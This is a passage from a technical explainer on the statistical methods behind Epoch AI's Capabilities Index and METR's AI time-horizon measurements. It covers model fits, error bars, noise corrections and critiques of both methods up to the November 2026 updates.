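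The fit was useful but rough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a cross-validated mean squared error of 0.0098, so a typical prediction missed by about 10 percentage points. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained 81% of the variance on average. The estimated capabilities also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an $R^2$ of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA-Diamond scores alone.

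A second equation, which replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted about as well, with a mean squared error of 0.0095. On the straight line, going from 80% to 90% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%, while on the S-curve it takes twice as much. Because the two fits are so close, the size of one capability unit depends partly on which equation the researchers choose.

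The paper's error bars are hard to interpret. The researchers shifted one AI model's capability until the total squared error of the fit rose by 5%, and drew the bar to that point, but the 5% doesn't correspond to any probability. In a textbook least-squares fit of this size, moving one value to the end of its 95% interval would raise the total by less than 0.4%, so the bars are probably much too wide to serve as confidence intervals. An AI model's bar could also widen when scores for other AI models are added, even if those scores provide no new information about it, because they increase the total error and 5% of a larger total allows a larger shift.

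Most AI models score near zero on the newest benchmarks. The curve is almost flat at such low scores, and the researchers think this makes the fit overestimate the benchmarks' difficulty.

### A simulated alarm for faster progress

The researchers also tested how soon the index would reveal a sudden acceleration. They simulated AI models whose capabilities started to improve faster on a known date, gave each model scores on a quarter of the benchmarks, and fitted the index to those scores. They then fitted two connected lines to the leading models' index scores and flagged an acceleration if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor.

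With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than any other factor tested. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the AI models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* for general readers calls this detection reliable. In the full paper, the method also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that progress has just doubled in speed. With a 38% false alarm rate, an alarm should raise that chance only to about 23%, even if the method never misses a real doubling. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to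 investigate.

On the real data, the method put a break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2 for setting off the alarm.

### The Bayesian version

In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives two reasons: the uncertainty estimates are better justified, and users can compare AI models directly. In September, Epoch AI gave 90% intervals of 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3, but calculating an interval for the gap between them also requires knowing how the two errors are related. The joint draws from a Bayesian fit provide that interval.

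The equation for the expected score, now written $\mu$, is the same as before. The new part describes how actual scores scatter around it. Epoch AI gives each benchmark its own noise level $\sigma_b$, which is the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%. Elsewhere the standard deviation is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

With $\sigma_b=0.1$, scores scatter by 10 points at an expected score of 50%, by 6 at 90% and by 2.8 at 98%. The scores follow a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1:

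$$\text{score}\sim\text{Beta}\big(\mu\phi,\;(1-\mu)\phi\big),\qquad \phi=\frac{1}{4\sigma_b^2}-1$$

This noise has the same form as sampling error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, with $n=1/(4\sigma_b^2)$. A noise level of $\sigma_b=0.1$ therefore gives every score the sampling error of a benchmark with 25 independent items, even if the actual benchmark has 500.

The priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range. Slopes and noise levels have hierarchical priors, which matter most for benchmarks with few scores. The prior for the typical noise level is centred on 0.1, in line with the first version's 10-point errors.

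Epoch AI fits all the parameters in PyMC with four chains. Capabilities, difficulties and slopes are strongly correlated in the fit. For example, if a benchmark is harder than it seemed, every AI model that did well on it is probably more capable than it seemed. With PyMC's default settings, the sampler needed about 12,000 draws per chain. Epoch AI now runs a short pilot to estimate the correlations, after which 1,000 draws per chain are usually enough. It reports the mean of each AI model's draws and a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

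Least squares treats a 3-point miss at 95% the same as a 3-point miss at 50%, but under the new noise formula the miss at 95% is much less likely. Compared with constant noise, the new formula gives a score of 95% about five times as much influence on the capability estimate, relative to a score of 50%. Estimates for strong AI models therefore depend more on small differences near the top of old benchmarks.

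Index scores published before and after the change of method may not be comparable. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a profile of the statistician who leads work on the index, lists GPT-6 Astra as the leader in September 2026 with 166. A week after Epoch AI published the new method, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Those 8 points would be about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for reasoning models, but part of the gap may come from the change of method. Even without such a change, new results can shift an AI model's index score while its own benchmark scores stay the same, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. To measure the gap, a forecaster should take both index scores from the same fit.

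### How precisely one benchmark locates an AI model

The same rise in score can mean different gains in capability. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an index value of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
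| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

An AI model series whose score rises from 40% to 60% on WeirdML has gained about 10 index points. The same rise on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, is a gain of about 4. At 14 points a year, the WeirdML gain represents nearly nine months of progress and the ARC-AGI gain just over three.

The slope also determines how well a benchmark works as a sensor, as does the distance between the AI model and the benchmark's difficulty. Dividing the noise in the score by the steepness of the curve gives the error in capability from a single score:

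$$SE_C=\frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

If both benchmarks had a noise level of 0.1, the errors in index points would be:

| AI model's capability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| equal to the difficulty | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 points above | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 20 points above | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| 30 points above | 9.1 | 22 |

The steeper benchmark measures AI models near its difficulty more precisely, but it stops being useful sooner. If a series of models gains 14 index points a year, ARC-AGI would provide almost no information about its newest models within two years of the series reaching 50%. Measuring a long trend requires either many steep benchmarks of increasing difficulty or fewer shallow ones.

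These figures treat the slope and difficulty as known. For a new benchmark they are uncertain too, which makes the error larger.

### The trouble with perfect scores

A beta distribution doesn't cover scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of these values affects the index.

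The formulas show how it can. For a benchmark with a noise level of 0.1, the table gives the capability that best fits a perfect score when no other benchmark is taken into account:

| Value used in place of 100% | Best-fitting expected score | Points above the difficulty, slope 0.08 | Points above the difficulty, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.4% | 45 | 17 |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 55 | 21 |
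| 99.99% | 99.3% | 61 | 23 |

Scores on other benchmarks limit the error that a perfect score can cause in an AI model's estimated capability. Epoch AI includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and those scores usually indicate its capability much more precisely than a perfect score can. The choice matters most for leading AI models, which have the most perfect scores, the fewest mid-range ones, and the greatest influence on claims about recent progress.

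Knowing the number of items would help in handling perfect scores. Getting 30 out of 30 items right is compatible with a true accuracy of 89%, but replacing 100% with 99.9% treats that result much like 999 out of 1,000. A statistical model that uses the count of correct answers, such as the beta-binomial, can handle a perfect score without replacing it.

### What the intervals leave out

After the fit, Epoch AI rescales every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two AI models therefore have no uncertainty, and the errors in their capabilities move into everyone else's intervals. Suppose that before the rescaling each AI model has an independent error worth 2 index points. Afterwards the standard deviations are:

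| Index value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| the two anchors | 0 |
| 140 | 2.4 |
| 150, for an AI model other than GPT-5 | 2.8 |
| 174 | 5.4 |

An AI model at 174 is 2.2 times as far from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the index as GPT-5 is, so an error in GPT-5's estimated capability shifts that model's score by 2.2 times as much. AI models with similar scores share nearly all of this extra error. For two models at 171 and 174, the joint draws would give the gap a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Someone who treated the published intervals as independent would get 7.4 points and might wrongly conclude that the index can't distinguish the two models.

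The anchors affect trends in a similar way. In the same example, the distance between the anchors has an error of about 14%, which carries over to every yearly rate of progress. This error affects an estimate that progress runs at 14 points a year, but not an estimate that progress has doubled in speed, because it changes both rates by the same factor.

The single noise term is a more serious limitation, because each benchmark's $\sigma_b$ has to cover sampling error, run-to-run variance, differences in configuration, and the particular strengths of each AI model. At an expected score of 50%, sampling error on 500 independent items is 2.2 points, so if the total noise is 10 points, nearly all of it must come from the other sources. On a 30-item exam, sampling error alone would be 9.1 points.

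The fit has no input for the number of runs either, so one run by a developer counts as much as an average of 16 runs by Epoch AI. This usually reduces precision only slightly. If a single run contributes 2.5 points to a total noise of 10 points, removing that contribution would only reduce the total to 9.7. The loss is greater on benchmarks that the index predicts well. If the total is 4 points, removing the same contribution would reduce it to 3.1.

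Differences in configuration are a bigger problem because they may not average out. The external benchmarks in the index generally don't use the same scaffold for every AI model, so a better scaffold can raise a model's estimated capability. The noise term can only represent scatter around the curve, so the intervals would stay narrow despite this error.

Epoch AI also uses each AI model's best result on each benchmark when it has results from several settings, as *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out. The best setting may be high reasoning effort on one benchmark and medium effort on another, in which case the index reflects a combination of settings that nobody runs. Picking the best score also biases the index upward.

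An AI model's deviations on different benchmarks are clearly not independent, although the fit assumes they are. In most generations, Claude models have done better on software engineering and worse on mathematics than their overall values predict. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's separate index for mathematics and 164 on the one for software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress.

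Correlated deviations can make an interval much too narrow. Suppose an AI model has ten benchmark scores, each of which estimates its capability with an error of 5 points. The combined error is 1.6 points if the errors are independent, but 3.0 points if the correlation between them is 0.3. In the extreme case, someone splits a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty. The index would then give that benchmark about twice the weight and produce a narrower interval, even though the model has given no new answers.

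Developers might also train for the benchmarks they like to report, which would raise all of those scores together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked for this by fitting the index separately to benchmarks that leading developers had reported and to benchmarks they hadn't. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the paper's estimated rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37. The test therefore didn't establish that the effect exists, but it couldn't rule out an effect equal to a few months of progress.

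Leaving out benchmarks at random gives a rough idea of how much the selection matters. The slope was 0.55 units per year with the full set, and its 95% range over 100 random selections was 0.43 to 0.64. That range includes some of the effect of uneven strengths, but not the effect of a bias that all the benchmarks share.

### Why the fit ignores release dates

Leaving release dates out of the fit keeps a later trend analysis from being circular. Epoch AI also leaves out developers and training compute, which avoids the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, combined the estimated capabilities with training compute and found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, with estimates from individual families of AI models ranging from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50. If the fit had assumed a relationship between compute and capability,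 some of that result would have come from the assumption.

The choice of prior also matters for surprising releases. Bogaart and colleagues note that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A prior centred on that trend and as precise as the benchmark evidence would have halved the difference.

The drawback is that the fit doesn't correct scores that are high by luck, so a forecaster who selects the record-setters will tend to select lucky AI models. The four-axis index tries to represent this uncertainty by identifying the record-setters again in every draw, so a different AI model can lead each time. This is better than treating the leaders as known, but the highest of several noisy scores is still too high on average. Its developers limit the problem by using mainly AI models whose abilities can be estimated precisely from the data. A forecaster could also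 apply shrinkage in a separate step after the fit, which would keep assumptions about time out of the published index.

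## METR's time horizons, 2025 to 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizons, which use the time a skilled person needs for a task as their unit. This unit is easier to understand than a score on Epoch AI's index, where a value of 150 has no meaning outside the index. But it adds a source of error that the index doesn't have, because METR has to measure people as well as AI models.

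### The March 2025 method

METR timed people with relevant expertise on 66 very short tasks and two other sets, HCAST (software tasks) and RE-Bench (AI research problems). A task's length is the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the times of the people who succeeded. If nobody succeeded, a researcher estimated the length. Each AI model then attempted each task several times, usually eight, and METR marked every attempt as a pass or a fail.

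METR fits a separate logistic curve to each AI model's results. Barry gives the formula in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a research note for METR:

$$\text{logit}(p)=\beta\,(\ln h-\ln t)$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $p$ is the AI model's chance of completing it, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. The formula resembles the two-parameter model from item response theory, but it uses the time humans take instead of an estimated difficulty, and it has a slope for each AI model instead of each item.

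METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. It equals $h/4^{1/\beta}$. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon $h$ of roughly 12 hours and a slope $\beta$ of roughly 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, with up to 20 in a family. Each task is weighted by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 20 counts as much as about 4.5 single tasks. METR computes the confidence interval with a three-level bootstrap. It draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. The interval therefore accounts for sampling error and run-to-run variance, but not for errors in the task lengths or a poor choice of curve.

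The last step is to fit a least-squares line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. This gave the original doubling time of seven months.

METR runs the bootstrap separately for each AI model, so the intervals don't show how much error two models share from attempting the same few long tasks.

### Longer tasks and a corrected mistake

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, so METR needed longer ones as AI models improved. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added long tasks and dropped some flawed ones. METR (2026) reported that this narrowed the intervals for recent AI models. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

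However, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more, and it estimated the lengths of the rest. The trend also depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. METR did not recalculate the horizons of AI models from before 2023, so it could not compare growth rates on the old and new suites over the whole period.

Until March 3, 2026, METR's calculation also mistakenly included a penalty on the square of the slope (regularization), which made every curve slightly too flat. The effect on the horizon depends on how capable the AI model is. A strong AI model succeeds at most tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near the end of the suite, and a flatter curve crosses later. If an AI model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 7.2 hours with a slope of 0.7 and 10.1 hours with a slope of 0.6.

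Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 14.5 hours to about 12. The mistake had made recent progress look slightly faster than it was, though a 20% error is only about a third of a doubling.

Even after the correction, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the width to the task suite, which the model had nearly saturated. The suite had few very long tasks, and many of their lengths were guesses. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval comes from extending the curve beyond the data. If horizons double every four months, going from 5.3 to 66 hours takes about 15 months.

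Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally and also looks at the raw results. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths over 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Those counts don't give a precise horizon, but they are good evidence that the model could do some day-long tasks.

### Other curves through the same results

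The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. METR fits the curve by maximum likelihood, in which a failure where the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as much as one where it predicts 50%. A flatter curve avoids such large penalties. It also raises the 50% horizon of a strong AI model and lowers its 80% horizon.

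Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though a better record should not shorten a model's horizon. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

Barry then tried 11 alternatives to METR's curve. One gave all AI models the same slope. Another capped the chance of success at 99.5%, because people fail even trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 tries. Others used curves with thicker tails or a survival curve from medical statistics, or averaged the success rates of tasks with similar lengths. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most methods gave recent AI models shorter 50% horizons than METR's curve did, by up to 35%.

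Barry compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results from the rest. The common slope predicted best on both error measures. Estimating a separate slope for each AI model apparently adds more noise than information. With a common slope, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 8.4 hours.

The choice of tasks mattered at least as much. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public tasks. Barry suspects the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can move a horizon, which METR's bootstrap already takes into account.

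### Noise in the task lengths

The bootstrap does not account for errors in the human times. Barry estimated the size of these errors from tasks that several people had completed, and from tasks with both a researcher's estimate and real times. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4. With four successful people per task, by the same formula, 80% of the averages would be within a factor of about 1.7.

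Task length is the horizontal variable of the logistic curve, so errors in task length flatten the curve's slope. Like the regularization mistake, this raises the 50% horizons of the strongest AI models and lowers 80% horizons.

The tasks with the longest estimates are also likely to be shorter than estimated, for the same reason that record scores are likely to be lucky. Suppose that tasks have a median length of 30 minutes, that the natural logarithms of their lengths have a standard deviation of 1.5, and that researchers' estimates have an error of 1.05 on the same scale, as Barry found. The best guess for a task estimated at 16 hours is about 5 hours.

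Barry's simplest check was to cap all task lengths at 8 hours. This reduced the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't be the only reason for the long horizons.

The second check was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the task lengths, but an analyst can add more, watch what happens to the horizon and extend the pattern backwards:

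1. Choose a noise level $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, the added noise has as much variance as the noise already in the data.
2. Multiply every task length by a random factor with that variance and fit the horizon again. Barry did this 200 times at each level and left the very short tasks unchanged.
3. Fit a curve to the results, in this case $h_\lambda/h_0=e^{k\lambda}$, where $h_0$ is the original horizon and $h_\lambda$ the horizon with added noise.
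4. Extend the curve to $\lambda=-1$, where the total noise would be zero. The corrected horizon is $h_0e^{-k}$.

For Opus 4.6 with METR's curve, the correction was −36%, so $k$ is about 0.45. A second dose of noise would raise the horizon by about 57%, and removing the first dose should lower it from 12 hours to 7.6. The correction also brought the different curves closer together. The table gives 50% horizons in hours:

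| Curve | Full suite, uncorrected | Full suite, corrected | Private tasks only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| survival curve | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The agreement is encouraging, but SIMEX extrapolates a trend beyond the data. In the simulations, one extra dose of noise had effects ranging from no change to a 150% increase, so Barry can't rule out a true correction anywhere between zero and −60%. The corrected values for the full suite are inside METR's interval for Opus 4.6, while those for private tasks are close to its lower end of 5.3 hours.

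Task-length noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of AI models released before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would lower the newest points, leave the older ones almost unchanged, and make the recent trend less steep. A 36% reduction is about two thirds of a doubling, or two to three months of progress at that period's pace.

### Four growth shapes, one set of data

METR fits its curves first and its trend line afterwards. Moss, whose forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* appeared in February 2026, fitted both together with Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics. In this statistical model, each task has its own difficulty, which depends partly on the logarithm of human time and partly on a random deviation. The abilities of the AI models follow one of four growth shapes. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years, with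 95% credible intervals:

| Growth of ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| saturating | almost never | almost never |

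If ability grows linearly, the horizon doubles at a constant rate, which Moss estimated at once every 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1). In the quadratic and power-law fits, horizons grew faster than exponentially. The four shapes predicted left-out data almost equally well.

Each interval in the table is valid only if its growth shape is correct. A forecaster who is unsure of the shape needs an interval that spans several rows, but can't get the weights for those rows from the results. Moss also warns that the intervals are too narrow because the fit treats human completion times as exact.

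A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 might distinguish the shapes better, and expected linear or slightly faster growth to fit best. Moss added the older AI models, but the scores were still close. The longer series has a visible kink shortly before the newer data begin, and none of the four smooth shapes fits it well.

### What 80% success means

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can be defined in two ways, which Moss calls typical and marginal. The typical horizon is the length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which the model would complete 80% of randomly chosen tasks.

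Suppose an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty, but half of the one-hour tasks are 2 logits easier than average and half are 2 logits harder. Its chances are then 97% on the easier tasks and 35% on the harder ones, which average to 66%. The average is below 80% because the extra difficulty lowers its chance more than the reduced difficulty raises it. If its chance on a task of average difficulty is 50%, the corresponding chances are 88% and 12%, which average to 50%, so the two definitions give the same 50% horizon.

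Typical and marginal horizons can differ greatly at 80% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR had published about 15 minutes. Using the marginal definition delays the forecast date for an 80% horizon of one month by 11 to 20 months, depending on the assumed shape of growth.

Moss argued that METR's figures were close to the typical definition and therefore far too high for a random task. METR staff disagreed in the comments. They said that METR's curve for an AI model includes all attempts at tasks of a given length, easy and hard, so the spread in difficulty already flattens the curve. This brings METR's 80% horizon closer to the marginal one, although METR never explicitly averages over difficulty. Moss accepted that METR's method does not give the typical horizon, but doubted that it gives the marginal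 one.

A statistician working with METR had built a separate Bayesian version that used the marginal definition. Its 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice METR's published figures, while Moss's were far below them. The two probably differ because they handle task lengths differently. If a researcher estimates 30 minutes for a task that takes two hours, the task will look unusually hard for its length. Moss's fit treats this as real variation in difficulty, which shortens the marginal horizon. The statistician calculated horizons only for tasks that people had completed, which leaves out most of that error.

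The METR statistician's approach is better justified, since a mistake in timing people should not count against an AI model. But few of the longest tasks have human times, so the approach has little data in the range where the best AI models' horizons fall. The choice of approach affects the 50% horizon much less.

### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They gave each task $i$ a difficulty with three parts:

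$$\theta_i=f(\log_2 T_i)+\xi_{F(i)}+\varepsilon_i$$

$T_i$ is the human time, and $f$ is a flexible curve that can rise at different rates but never fall. The family effect $\xi_{F(i)}$ makes all tasks in a family harder or easier together and replaces METR's square-root weights. $\varepsilon_i$ is the task's own deviation. An AI model's log-odds of success are its ability minus a multiple of this difficulty.

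They also used a beta-binomial distribution to allow for correlation between repeated attempts. Of the sets of attempts by one AI model at one task, 83% were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if every attempt were independent and the time a task takes humans determined the chance of success. AI models usually either can or can't do a given task, so more attempts at the same tasks would barely narrow METR's intervals.

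The fitted curve $f$ is nearly straight over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI models than a typical 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold increases.

A flat stretch also magnifies errors. If difficulty rises a fifth as fast there as elsewhere, an error in estimated ability that would normally lengthen a horizon by 20% multiplies it by 2.5. Many AI models from the GPT-4 period had horizons in this range. The new estimates for six of these models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, differ substantially from the old ones, and some fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

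To check whether the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curves on four fifths of the task families, predicted results on the rest, and compared these predictions with those of the common-slope curve that had done best in Barry's tests. The flexible curves had lower average error on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models in the middle of the range, and the evidence for any single AI model was usually inconclusive. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

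This criticism therefore weakens the trend less than it does the individual horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the estimated abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2=0.996$), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart can thus be read as a good measure of general ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

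Nobody knows whether the nearly straight relationship will continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again, horizons could rise sharply with little real progress, and if it steepens, they could stall while AI models keep improving. The relationship may also be weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply the method to video-understanding tasks, where human time correlated poorly with AI success.

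### When all the human times are wrong together

Independent errors in task lengths partly average out over 228 tasks, but shared errors do not. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how both kinds affect the doubling time. The analysis included uncertainty from small numbers of human attempts, from researchers' estimates and from failed attempts.

Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If errors in the human times are independent of the errors METR's bootstrap already includes, they add about 30% to the variance. The choice of tasks is still the larger problem, as Barry judged.

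A shared error could have a much larger effect, since METR's timed workers may all be faster or slower than the skilled people a reader has in mind. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. This is close to Barry's estimate that one standard deviation in individual times is a factor of 2.2.

But the doubling time hardly changes, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 adds a constant on a logarithmic scale. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. So errors in the human times are unlikely to explain much of the gap between the original estimate of seven months and Moss's 4.3 months. The two estimates also cover different periods and different sets of tasks.

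METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded at a task. Someone who gives up after five hours would probably have needed longer than someone who finished in three, so the averages are too short. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Barry's SIMEX correction lowers them, by a similar amount for Opus 4.6, but the two corrections don't simply cancel because SIMEX changes the newest AI models most.

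METR's doubling time could be biased if METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. Suppose people on one-minute tasks work at average speed and people on ten-hour tasks work twice as fast as average. The true range of task lengths would then be 10.2 doublings instead of 9.2. AI models that progressed across the whole range would have made one more doubling than METR counted, so METR's doubling time would be about 10% too long.

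### The November 2026 update

By autumn 2026, the January suite could no longer measure the best AI models well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results on new, harder tasks. Some would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

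Changing the tasks makes it harder to extend the old series. If the new tasks are harder for AI models than old tasks of the same length, an equally capable model will get a shorter horizon on them.

The same problem makes forecasts hard to score. In January, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. In March, Cotra raised it to over 100 hours for the kind of software tasks in METR's suite. Testing either forecast fairly would require tasks like those in the old suite, but that suite had none longer than 30 hours.

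METR's update includes a section of robustness checks and three technical appendices. One covers difficulty estimation and human timing, another diagnostics for the time horizons, and the third describes a statistical approach called MCI modelling. The first two deal with the parts of the method that Barry, Nguyen and Fithian, and ErnestScribbler had found most uncertain.

The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement, where progress is harder to measure. In one, AI models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, AI models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. AI models remain weaker at judgement tasks than at coding. A time horizon requires a clear pass or fail, so the trend mainly describes work with checkable answers.
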